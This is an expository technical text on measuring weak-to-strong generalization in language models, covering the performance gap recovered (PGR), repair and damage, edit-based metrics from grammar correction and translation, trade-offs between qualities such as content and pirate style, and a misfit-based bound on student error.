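The score test ignores the size of a change, but it is easy to include. Let wᵢ and sᵢ be the supervisor's and student's scores on input i, out of n inputs. Repair is the average improvement, with losses counted as zero, and damage is the average loss, with improvements counted as zero:

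repair = (1/n) Σ max(sᵢ − wᵢ, 0)

damage = (1/n) Σ max(wᵢ − sᵢ, 0)

On each input, the first term minus the second is just sᵢ − wᵢ. Repair minus damage is therefore the student's average score minus the supervisor's, which is the numerator of PGR:

PGR = (repair − damage) / (ceiling's average − supervisor's average)

The following example has four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
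|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Student | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ceiling | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Improvement | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (repair) |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 (damage) |

The gap is 3 points, so PGR is (1.5 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. Two other students would have the same PGR. The first, scoring 3, 6, 7 and 8, would improve every output by a point, with a repair of 1 and no damage. The second, scoring 8, 8, 6 and 2, would match the ceiling on the supervisor's two worst outputs but lower its best one by 5 points, with a repair of 2.25 and a damage of 1.25.

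With right-or-wrong answers, repair is the share of questions on which the student corrects the supervisor, and damage is the share on which the student is wrong but the supervisor was right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares old and new versions of a model, calls these changes positive and negative flips. That paper divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number the old version answered correctly. In the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, student A missed 35 of the 700 questions its supervisor got right, so the rate is 3.5 percent by the first method and 5 percent by the second.

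*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extends flips to graded scores. It reports the share of outputs that improved, the share that got worse, and the average size of the change in each group. Multiplying the share that improved by its average change gives repair, and the same calculation for the share that got worse gives damage. In the example with four inputs, half of the outputs improved by an average of 3 points, so repair is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

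Researchers finetuned successive versions of several models to summarize conversations and scored each summary by how many words it shared with a human-written one. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose only from 32.06 to 32.28, and 49 percent of the summaries scored worse. When Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, the average rose by 6.6 points, but 33 percent still scored worse. Some of these losses are probably unimportant, since a summary can lose points just by using different words. Random variation also adds to both the measured repair and the measured damage.

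Echterhoff and colleagues also reduced the losses by training the new version to imitate the old one wherever its own prediction was wrong, and otherwise to imitate an ordinary finetuned copy of itself. For the Llama models, the share of worse summaries fell from 49 to 41 percent, and the average score rose by another 2.5 points.

Losses matter when a model is updated because people get used to what it does well, and the update can make it worse at those things. They matter for a different reason in weak-to-strong generalization. If the supervisor is a person, losses include cases where the model departs from what that person correctly asked for.

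Like PGR, repair and damage are trustworthy only if each step between scores represents the same difference in quality. The shares of outputs that improved and got worse do not depend on this, so they are worth reporting when a judge's scores may only rank outputs without measuring how much better one is than another.

### Counting edits in grammar correction

Researchers who build programs to correct grammar have long had to score partial correction. They usually list the edits a program made to a text and compare them with the edits a human annotator made. Precision is the share of the program's edits that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the program also made. A single score, F0.5, combines the two:

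F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score gives precision twice the weight of recall. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that researchers generally consider it more important for a program to be precise than to correct every error. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) gives the same reason for using F0.5, saying that a program should suggest corrections only with high confidence.

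Suppose a text has ten errors. One program makes five edits, four of them correct, and another makes 16, eight of them correct.

| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious program | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Bold program | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The bold program corrects twice as many errors but also makes eight unwanted edits, so F0.5, which weights precision more than recall, ranks it lower. Recall is similar to repair, and low precision is a sign of damage. PGR weights repair and damage equally, so one point of damage cancels exactly one point of repair.

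A metric that matches a program's edits against an annotator's can give a partial fix no credit. *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction* (Felice and Briscoe, 2015) gives the example "Machine is design to help people." The annotator changes "Machine" to "Machines" and "is design" to "are designed". A program that changes only "design" to "designed" improves the sentence, but its edit matches neither of the annotator's, so its precision, recall and F0.5 are all zero.

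A program that makes only wrong edits scores zero, the same as one that leaves the text alone. Felice and Briscoe therefore proposed comparing the text word by word with a correct version, before and after the program edits it. Their accuracy score gives edits, right or wrong, twice the weight of words left alone. They divide a rise in accuracy by the gap between the original accuracy and a perfect score, and a fall by the original accuracy. Marx and Cummings proposed the same rule for physics tests.

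In one of their examples, six of ten words are correct, so the original accuracy is 0.60. A program that fixes all four errors but spoils one correct word scores 0.87, which closes two thirds of the gap between 0.60 and 1. Another program fixes all four errors but spoils all six correct words. It scores 0.40, a third lower than the original, although its F0.5 of 0.45 is higher than the zero for doing nothing.

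When Felice and Briscoe used their measure to rescore 12 programs from a 2014 competition, only one had improved the text. That program had corrected less than 3 percent of the errors and had an F0.5 of only 12 out of 100, while a program with an F0.5 of 43 had made the text slightly worse. The teams had probably built their programs to score well on F0.5, the competition's official measure. People's judgments don't settle which measure is better. According to *Grammatical Error Correction*, the first studies found a weak negative correlation between Felice and Briscoe's measure and human judgments, but a later study found it the best single measure across several kinds of text.

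Edit matching has become less reliable because language models tend to rewrite text. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) notes that models asked only to correct grammar also swap synonyms and rephrase clauses that were already fine. This counts as a fault if the aim is to keep the writer's wording, but may not if the aim is to produce fluent text.

Ryu and colleagues tested how rewrites affect the scores. Across 12 grammar-correction systems, rankings by ERRANT, a standard edit-matching tool, had a correlation of 0.39 with people's rankings. When they added two sets of fluent human rewrites to the comparison, the correlation fell to −0.58. Their own evaluation model, trained partly to recognize whether each error had been resolved, reached 0.93 without the rewrites and 0.98 with them.

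Another approach gives credit for edits that nearly match. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) uses a language model to turn each edit into a vector that represents how it changes the sentence's meaning. It then pairs the program's edits with the annotator's, and an edit earns more credit the closer it is to its partner. Anything left unmatched counts as overcorrection if it came from the program and undercorrection if it came from the annotator. This method agreed with human rankings better than exact matching did, especially for texts with many edits.

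### Editing distance and severity in translation

Translation researchers had already faced the problem that many different outputs can be acceptable. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines the translation edit rate (TER) as the smallest number of edits that would turn a translation into a reference translation, divided by the reference's length in words. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase.

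In one example, a translation moves "this week" to the start of the sentence, has "the Saudis" instead of "Saudi Arabia" and omits "American". Matching it to the 13-word reference takes four edits, a translation edit rate (TER) of 31 percent, even though the two sentences mean almost the same thing.

In human-targeted TER (HTER), a person edits each translation as little as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and then the edits are counted. On the test sentences, TER with four references averaged 49.6 edits per 100 words, and HTER averaged 33.5. The editing was slow, taking three to seven minutes per sentence.

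HTER depends on who does the editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), average scores differed by more than 10 points between a group of translators and a group of language-technology experts, possibly because the translators were more used to following editing guidelines. Editors also miss errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, editors changed 68 percent of the best translation system's output but only 35 percent of a set of human translations, although the human translations had more serious errors overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that mistakes in human translations look familiar and are easier to overlook. HTER counts missed errors as correct text, which would be a serious problem with outputs that people cannot fully check.

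The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much they matter. Changing "unanimously" to "narrowly" counts as one edit, the same as replacing a word with a synonym. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) likewise warns that edit distances are an imperfect measure of the work of correcting errors.

*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) therefore divides the gain in quality by the amount of editing. In one setting, a program changed 580 of 1,012 sentences. The median ratio was positive, so at least half of the changed sentences got better, but the average was negative, which the median alone would not have shown. The paper attributes the negative average to a minority of large edits that brought little improvement.

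In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error in a translation and rates its severity. In the guidelines that *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reproduces, a minor error is wording that could be better or more natural, and a major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text difficult to read or less usable. Annotators also mark missing text as an error, so deleting a false claim replaces one error with another, though possibly a less severe one.

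A passage's score is the sum of its errors' weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives a minor error a weight of 1, or 0.1 for most minor punctuation errors. A passage too garbled to annotate gets 25, the same as five major errors. In *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), each passage's score is averaged over annotators and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

When errors are weighted by severity, a student can partly fix a single error. Suppose a council voted 7 to 4, but the supervisor writes that it voted unanimously and the student writes that it voted "by a clear majority". A judge might call the supervisor's claim a major error and the student's a minor one, because 7 to 4 is only arguably a clear majority. The weight falls from 5 to 1, so the student has removed 80 percent of the error.

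That 80 percent depends on the weights, which are conventions. *Experts, Errors, and Context* tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and dropped the critical category because the line between critical and major seemed too subjective. *LQM* (2026) gives critical errors a weight of 25 and *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives them 10, yet both present their number as the MQM weight. The 2024 paper tried four sets of weights, and its measure of ranking stability ranged from 0.05 to 0.27.

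In the following example, the student replaces its supervisor's only major error with three more minor ones.

| | Major errors | Minor errors | Score, major = 1 | Score, major = 5 | Score, major = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Student | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PGR | | | −1.00 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Lower scores are better here, but the PGR formula still works because both differences change sign. If all errors count equally, the student did worse than its supervisor, but if a major error counts as much as ten minor ones, the student closed almost two thirds of the gap.

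### Which measures work when the student writes afresh

Matching edits does not work for a student that never saw the supervisor's draft. We could treat the differences between its output and that draft as edits, but most would be unrelated to the supervisor's errors.

*Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022) compares programs that correct mistakes in human translations with an ordinary translation model. On one dataset, the translation model matched 31.4 percent of the reference corrections, more than three times as many as the paper's own correction program, but only 3.3 percent of its apparent edits matched a reference correction. Its F0.5 was 4.0, against 28.4 for the correction program. The low precision shows that the translation model changed a lot, but many of those changes may have been equally good wording.

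Measures that evaluate each output separately still work. A judge can mark the errors in the supervisor's summary and the student's without comparing their wording. HTER also works, because the editor changes each output only as much as needed to make it acceptable. The editor would correct the curry recipe and the lasagna recipe separately, so it wouldn't matter that they have nothing in common. If the supervisor's summaries need 30 edits per 100 words, the student's need 18 and the ceiling's need 10, PGR is 12/20, or 0.60.

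We cannot tell from totals of this kind whether the student corrected its supervisor's errors or made fewer errors of its own elsewhere. To find out, a judge has to check whether the student corrected, avoided or repeated each of the supervisor's errors.

The preference for caution in grammar correction can also apply here. A researcher who thinks that spoiling a good output is twice as bad as failing to improve a poor one can count damage double. Of the three students with a PGR of 0.33, the one that improved every output by a point stays at 0.33. The student in the table falls to (1.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.17, and the one that ruined the supervisor's best output falls to (2.25 − 2.5) / 3, or −0.08. The ceiling in this example never scores below the supervisor. If a ceiling does score below the supervisor on some outputs, that damage should also count double in the denominator, so that a student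 identical to the ceiling still has a PGR of 1.

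## When one quality improves and another gets worse

A student can also do better than its supervisor on one quality and worse on another, sometimes within the same reply. A single score combines the gain and the loss, so PGR depends on how much weight the score gives each quality.

### Teaching a model to talk like a pirate

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) told small models to answer questions as a pirate would. When they asked Falcon 7B who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it said "Ahoy, me hearties!" but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

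The strong models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, were more factually accurate but wrote in an ordinary voice. The researchers never told them to talk like pirates, so the models could learn to do so only from the training answers. Ideally, a strong model would learn the voice from its supervisor and keep its own accuracy.

GPT-4o judged the students' replies to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 100 from AlpacaEval. It rated each reply's content and style separately from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged ten ratings. The content rating included accuracy, helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail, while the style rating measured how much the reply sounded like a pirate. One student wrote in a good pirate voice that porcupines shoot their quills at enemies, which is a myth, and got 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

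That student came from naive fine-tuning, which trains the strong model directly on the weak answers. Students trained this way learned the voice but scored well below the untrained model on content, and lower still when the supervisor's answers were worse. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one student said in character that it would be "instructin'" the user to come up with some, and gave none.

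The researchers' alternative, refinement, replaces the weak answers before training. They prompt the strong model with five of the supervisor's questions and answers, followed by a new question for it to answer. The model can infer the voice from the examples while relying on its own facts. Its refined answer about Billy the Kid named Paul Newman. The researchers then fine-tune the strong model on these new answers.

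The researchers compared refinement with two methods from Burns and colleagues. For the first, bootstrapping, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model of intermediate strength, on the small model's answers, then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. They couldn't use the second, the confidence technique, directly because they had no access to the GPT models' weights. As a substitute, they included every training question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own.

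The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on TruthfulQA after training with each method, with content before style.

| Supervisor | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Confidence stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

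With Llama 2 as the supervisor, bootstrapping scored highest on pirate style and lowest on answer quality. The confidence stand-in scored lowest on style and highest on answer quality, and refinement came close to the best score on both.

Somerstep and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified model in which the supervisor has the right persona but makes errors, and the strong model is accurate but mixes several personas. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how strongly training holds the student to the untrained strong model. The student's expected squared error is then at least

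(1 − λ)² × (supervisor's error)² + λ² × (untrained strong model's error)²

At λ = 0 the student inherits the supervisor's wrong facts, and at λ = 1 it keeps the strong model's wrong persona. Values in between leave some of both errors. If each error is 1, the minimum of this expression is 0.5, at λ = 0.5. The confidence stand-in acts like a higher λ, which fits its high content and low style scores. Refinement avoids the trade-off because it uses the weak answers only to identify the persona. The proof treats language models as linear regressions, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict actual scores.

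### Weighted totals

The simplest way to compare these students is a weighted total. If style has weight w,

total = (1 − w) × content + w × style

With Llama 2 as the supervisor, the TruthfulQA totals are as follows.

| Weight on style | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Confidence stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.36 | 4.02 | 7.64 |
| 25% | 7.50 | 4.95 | 6.54 |
| 50% | 7.66 | 6.11 | 5.15 |
| 95% | 7.96 | 8.19 | 2.66 |

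Refinement ranks first when style gets between about 10 and 89 percent of the weight, so most people would choose it. The choice is harder on AlpacaEval, where refinement scored 8.08 for content and 6.71 for style, and bootstrapping scored 6.14 and 8.65. With equal weights, both average 7.395. With Gemma 2B as the supervisor, bootstrapping wins there at equal weights, by 7.67 to 7.19.

The choice of weights doesn't matter when one method scores highest on every quality. With Falcon as the supervisor, for example, refinement had the highest content and style scores on both benchmarks, so it ranks first under any weights. Checking for this first can avoid an unnecessary argument about what the weights should be.

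As with rubric weights, the right choice depends on the use. A theme park might care most about the voice, while a museum with a talking pirate exhibit might care more about the facts. Equal weighting is also a choice, and *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses it when it adds a win rate for helpfulness to a score for honesty, subtracts the percentage of unsafe replies and divides by three. One more unsafe reply in every hundred cancels out a one-point gain in win rate, which seems far too lenient if the unsafe replies are dangerous.

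The honesty score in the same paper instead multiplies the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones, so a model that avoids falsehoods by never answering scores 0, where an average would give it 50 percent. Multiplying content by style would also break the AlpacaEval tie in favor of refinement, by 54.2 to 53.1.

Researchers can also use the weights in training, which changes how the model responds. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for sexually explicit writing. A model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright. A model trained with a weight of 0.5 refused the explicit part but offered to write a tamer romantic scene. The same weights determine which reply counts as the improvement.

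### One PGR for each quality

Reporting a separate PGR for each quality avoids having to choose weights. But the supervisor may already match the ceiling in the quality it is meant to teach, which leaves no gap to recover. In the invented example below, the ceiling is the strong model after training on accurate answers in a pirate voice. The last column measures recovery from the untrained strong model's score instead of the supervisor's, as *Trust Functions* does.

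| | Supervisor | Untrained strong model | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Style | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Undefined | 0.88 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Training lowered the strong model's content score from 8 to 6, even though the content PGR of 0.50 suggests that training went halfway toward correcting the supervisor's errors. Without the training, the content PGR would have been 1.

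Using the untrained model's score as the baseline doesn't help, because it equals the ceiling's score, which makes the denominator 0. Somerstep and colleagues expected this and treated the untrained model's content score as the best their students could achieve. A small difference between the two scores wouldn't help either. If the ceiling's content score were 8.1, the student's recovery would be −2/0.1, or −20.

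Style has no PGR because the supervisor and the ceiling have the same score for pirate style, which leaves no gap to recover. The PGR of the average is lower than the content PGR because the student's one-point loss in style lowers the numerator, while style adds nothing to the denominator.

Two other fractions describe this student better. It kept half of the strong model's lead over the supervisor in content, (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), and moved seven eighths of the way from the strong model's style score to the supervisor's, (8 − 1) / (9 − 1). Both fractions can be calculated without a trained ceiling.

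A strong model can start near the top of a scale because the scale measures the wrong thing. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a model's harmlessness score on one dataset was 0.999 out of 1 before training. The score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request counted as harmless. Training could hardly raise that score, even if the model still gave many unsafe answers.

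Somerstep and colleagues reported the untrained models' exact scores for another experiment. They wanted a strong model to write more often about women in male-dominated jobs. A language model wrote short biographies of famous women in 52 such jobs, then inserted factual errors to imitate a weak supervisor. One biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a French botanist. For refinement, the researchers asked the strong model to improve each biography, then trained it on the improved versions.

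They then asked the models for a story about someone in each job and counted how many of the main characters were women. They also asked for biographies of the original 52 women, and GPT-4o graded the biographies for accuracy from 0 to 10.

| | Accuracy | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, untrained | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, flawed biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
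| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, flawed biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

Training on the improved biographies raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share by 25 of the 29 points it needed to reach 100 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Training on the flawed biographies raised the share to 100 percent but lowered accuracy by more than a point. GPT-4o-mini had much less room to improve on representation, since its 8-point gap amounts to about four stories.

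The improved biographies still contained errors. Judith Love Cohen was an aerospace engineer whose work helped bring the crew of Apollo 13 home. The flawed version described her as a marine biologist who helped rescue a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The strong model corrected her profession but kept the false claim about the ship.

### Should a student have to beat the untrained strong model?

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the strong model without weak supervision. They object that Burns and colleagues compared students with their supervisors but not with this baseline. On this view, a student naively fine-tuned to talk like a pirate fails on content, even if its answers are much better than Falcon's.

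The objection does not account for a smaller experiment in the original paper. Burns and colleagues also tested the strong models on seven language tasks with only a prompt. Models of most sizes did poorly, but the largest did much better. With five correctly answered examples in the prompt, the largest models rivaled fine-tuned models on many tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that eliciting the largest models' knowledge was fairly easy, but PGR does not include these results.

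The main defense of PGR is that the supervisor is the right comparison for the question Burns and colleagues asked, which was whether a model that learns from a less capable supervisor stays stuck at the supervisor's level. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* instead measures how much the student gained from training, and gives this difference in aims as its reason for departing from PGR.

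The untrained strong model is also not always better than the supervisor. Many experiments start from a model that has learned only to predict text and may not attempt the task. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that a small model trained to follow instructions, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, may outperform the much larger Llama 3 70B without such training. With that pair, beating the supervisor is harder than beating the untrained strong model.

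Some students pass both tests. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that strong models trained on the written reasoning of much weaker ones performed far better than either did alone.

When outputs are scored on several qualities, "outperforms" is as ambiguous in a comparison with the untrained model as in one with the supervisor. The refined pirates scored much higher than the untrained model on style, and close to it or higher on content. If a student has better style but slightly worse content than the untrained model, whether it outperformed that model again depends on how the qualities are weighted. The objection matters most for content, where the supervisor had little to teach and could do harm. It matters less for style, where the untrained model scored much lower.

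Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, require that neither the weak answers alone nor the untrained strong model alone be enough to reach the target. The pirate task meets this condition because the voice comes from the weak model and the facts come from the strong one.

The follow-up also proves, within its mathematical framework, that naive fine-tuning and refinement both fall short of the target even with unlimited training questions. In refinement, the strong model has to infer the intended persona from a few examples, and it usually assigns some probability to the wrong ones. If it inferred the right persona 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the refined answers would be in the wrong voice, however many questions were refined. The 2024 paper showed that adding examples to each prompt rapidly reduces these errors,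 but with any fixed number of examples some usually remain.

To show that a better method is possible, Somerstep and colleagues sorted the strong model's answers into groups by similarity, found the group closest to the weak answers and fine-tuned the strong model on that group. This method uses the weak answers only to choose among the strong model's answers, so errors in the weak answers never enter the training data. In a new persona experiment with GPT-4o-mini, naive fine-tuning made the content worse and refinement transferred the persona only partly, while this method transferred the persona without making the content worse.

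The method works only if the strong model already gives the desired kind of answer some of the time, and an ordinary chat model rarely talks like a pirate. The researchers call their experiment a toy setting and say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The same conflict arises between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model can avoid harm by refusing to help. A researcher can require that neither average score falls, instead of weighting the two. This is the test that no quality gets worse, applied to average scores.

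In *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025), helpfulness and harmlessness both rose. The weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, wrote instructions for a 7-billion-parameter model rather than answers to train it on. Two reward models scored the larger model's replies, one for each quality. Reinforcement learning then trained the small model to write instructions that raised the weighted total of the two scores above what the larger model scored without them, so training used the untrained larger model as the baseline from the start.

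The main experiment gave the two qualities a weight of 0.5 each, and other experiments gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 or 0.9. The method beat the alternatives at all three weights, and a plot of the two scores showed gains in both. Gains in both scores are stronger evidence than a higher total at any one weighting, because they raise the total whatever the weights.

Ge and colleagues report an improvement of 134 percent, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret because reward scores usually have no natural zero. A rise from 0.5 to 1.17 is a gain of 134 percent. If we add 1 to every score, which changes no comparison between replies, the same rise is a gain of 45 percent, while PGR stays the same. Also, even with equal weights, if one reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as the other, its quality counts about twice as much.

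*MACPO* reports the two qualities separately for a 70-billion-parameter student with three smaller supervisors. The supervisors and the student learn from each other's good replies over several rounds, and learn to avoid bad replies that they generate themselves. A reward model scored the results from 0 to 100.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 38.30 | 58.49 |
| Confidence technique, adapted | 37.09 | 59.29 |
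| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 |

The adapted confidence technique mixes the student's own answers into the training data, much as in the pirate experiment. Compared with naive fine-tuning, it gained 0.80 points of harmlessness and lost 1.21 points of helpfulness. Its weighted total is higher only if harmlessness gets more than about 60 percent of the weight.

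The first round of MACPO scored 21 points higher than the confidence technique on helpfulness and 0.09 points lower on harmlessness. A rule that no score may fall would reject it, which makes little sense for a loss that small. The rule needs a tolerance at least as large as the random variation in the scores. By the third round, both scores were more than 10 points above the confidence technique's, so no tolerance was needed. Human judges also preferred MACPO's replies, in 91 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 69 percent for harmlessness.

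Another option is to set a minimum score for one quality and choose the method that scores highest on the other. With Llama 2 as the supervisor, requiring a TruthfulQA content score of at least 7 and then choosing the highest pirate-style score would select refinement. With a minimum of 7.5, only the confidence stand-in would qualify, and its style score was 2.38. A minimum makes sense if outputs below some level are useless or unsafe, but the level chosen can determine which method is selected.

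Two averages can also hide trade-offs within individual replies. MACPO tested helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts, so its scores don't show whether the replies that became more helpful also became less safe. Checking this requires a judge to rate both qualities on the same replies, as GPT-4o did in the pirate example.

The judge also has to score each quality separately. *MACPO* additionally used GPT-4 as a judge, but its helpfulness prompt included harmlessness and level of detail among the criteria for a single overall score. A reply that became safer but no more useful could therefore gain on both measures. The helpfulness prompt in *OrthAlign* (2025) instead limits the judge to how well a reply answers the question, even if the answer is harmful.

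## Correction as movement toward a target

When a model outputs a number and we know the correct one, we can measure correction without a judge, by how much closer the student's number is to the correct one than the supervisor's is. For such outputs, researchers have also proved how much a student must improve on its supervisor, given certain assumptions about what the student can learn.

### Gain and misfit

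Suppose two essays both deserve 4 points, and the supervisor gives them 2 and 4. The strong model can tell that the essays are equally good, so it always gives them the same score. The closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 3 for both.

The supervisor's mean squared error, its average squared distance from the correct scores, is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The student's is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The student's misfit, its average squared distance from the supervisor's labels, is also 1, which equals the drop in error from the supervisor to the student.

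Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under some assumptions the error always falls by at least the misfit. Let y be the correct outputs, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between a and b. Then

d(s, y) ≤ d(w, y) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is how far the student's outputs are from the supervisor's labels. The misfit comes from the part of the supervisor's error that the student could not learn, so a student that fits its training labels badly may be doing well.

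The theorem assumes that the strong model can learn the correct outputs. It also assumes that the outputs the model can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. Finally, it assumes that training finds the member of this set closest to the supervisor's labels. The set is convex if researchers train only the model's last layer and that layer is linear, because a weighted average of two linear functions is also linear.

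To see why the theorem holds, imagine moving the student's outputs a fraction t of the way toward the correct ones, to s + t(y − s). The set is convex and contains both s and y, so it also contains these new outputs. They cannot be closer to the supervisor's labels than s, which is already the closest. Writing this out and dividing by t gives

2 × average of (y − s)(s − w) + t × d(s, y) ≥ 0

This is true however small t is, so the average of (y − s)(s − w) cannot be negative. But

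d(w, y) = d(s, y) + d(s, w) + 2 × average of (y − s)(s − w)

and dropping the last term gives the theorem. In geometric terms, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the correct outputs meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. In the essay example the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the theorem reduces to Pythagoras's and the gain equals the misfit.

If the assumptions fail, the student can do worse than the supervisor. Suppose the two essays deserve 5 and 3, and the supervisor scores them perfectly. A student that has to give both the same score gives them 4. Its misfit is 1, and its error is also 1, while the supervisor's error is 0. Now suppose a student can only give scores of 1 or 4, which is not a convex set. If an essay deserves 4 and the supervisor gives it 2.4, the student gives it 1, the nearest available score. The supervisor's squared error is 2.56,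 and the student's is 9.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee for strong models that can only come close to the correct outputs. If the smallest error the strong model could reach is ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. Training on a limited number of examples weakens it further, by an amount inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving this second amount takes 16 times as many examples.

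### Tests on essays and molecules

Charikar and colleagues trained small language models to score essays by English learners from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary, and then trained a larger model on the small models' scores. They did the same with reviews of French public services and with the chemical properties of molecules. In simulations the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, and on the real data the gain broadly followed the misfit.

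The exact guarantee did less well. The theorem's upper limit on a student's error is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one set of molecules, the students' errors exceeded this limit by 0.04 to 0.17. On another, the limit averaged −0.89 for the largest supervisor, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The limit was still useful for choosing a supervisor. On both sets, the supervisor with the lowest limit produced the best student, although on a third set it did not.

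Misfit also doesn't show which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models so that the more capable one supervised, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

### A lower bound on PGR

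If the ceiling has no error, PGR is the fall in error divided by the supervisor's error, so the theorem gives

PGR ≥ misfit / supervisor's error

In the essay example, the bound is 1/2, which is also the actual PGR. The bound is attractive because we can calculate the misfit without any correct answers, although we need some to estimate the supervisor's error.

The bound is reliable only if the theorem's assumptions hold. On the molecules where the upper limit was negative, the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error, so the formula would give a PGR above 1 even though the student still made substantial errors.

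### Squared error and its root

Suppose the mean squared error falls from 4 for the supervisor to 1 for the student, and the ceiling has zero error. PGR is then 0.75. The root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the outputs, falls from 2 to 1, so PGR computed from it is 0.50. Taking a square root changes PGR, although some other changes of scale do not. With a zero-error ceiling, a PGR of p on the squared error becomes 1 − √(1 − p) on its root, which is lower for any student whose error is between the supervisor's and the ceiling's.

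In the essay example, PGR is 0.50 when measured by the average squared error and 0.29 when measured by its square root. It is 0 when measured by the average absolute error, because the student scored one essay a point more accurately than the supervisor and the other a point less accurately. The theorem is about the average squared error, so it doesn't rule out the student doing worse than the supervisor on individual outputs.

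Researchers use squared error in these proofs because the geometric arguments rely on it. This doesn't imply that a 2-point error on an essay is four times as harmful as a 1-point error.

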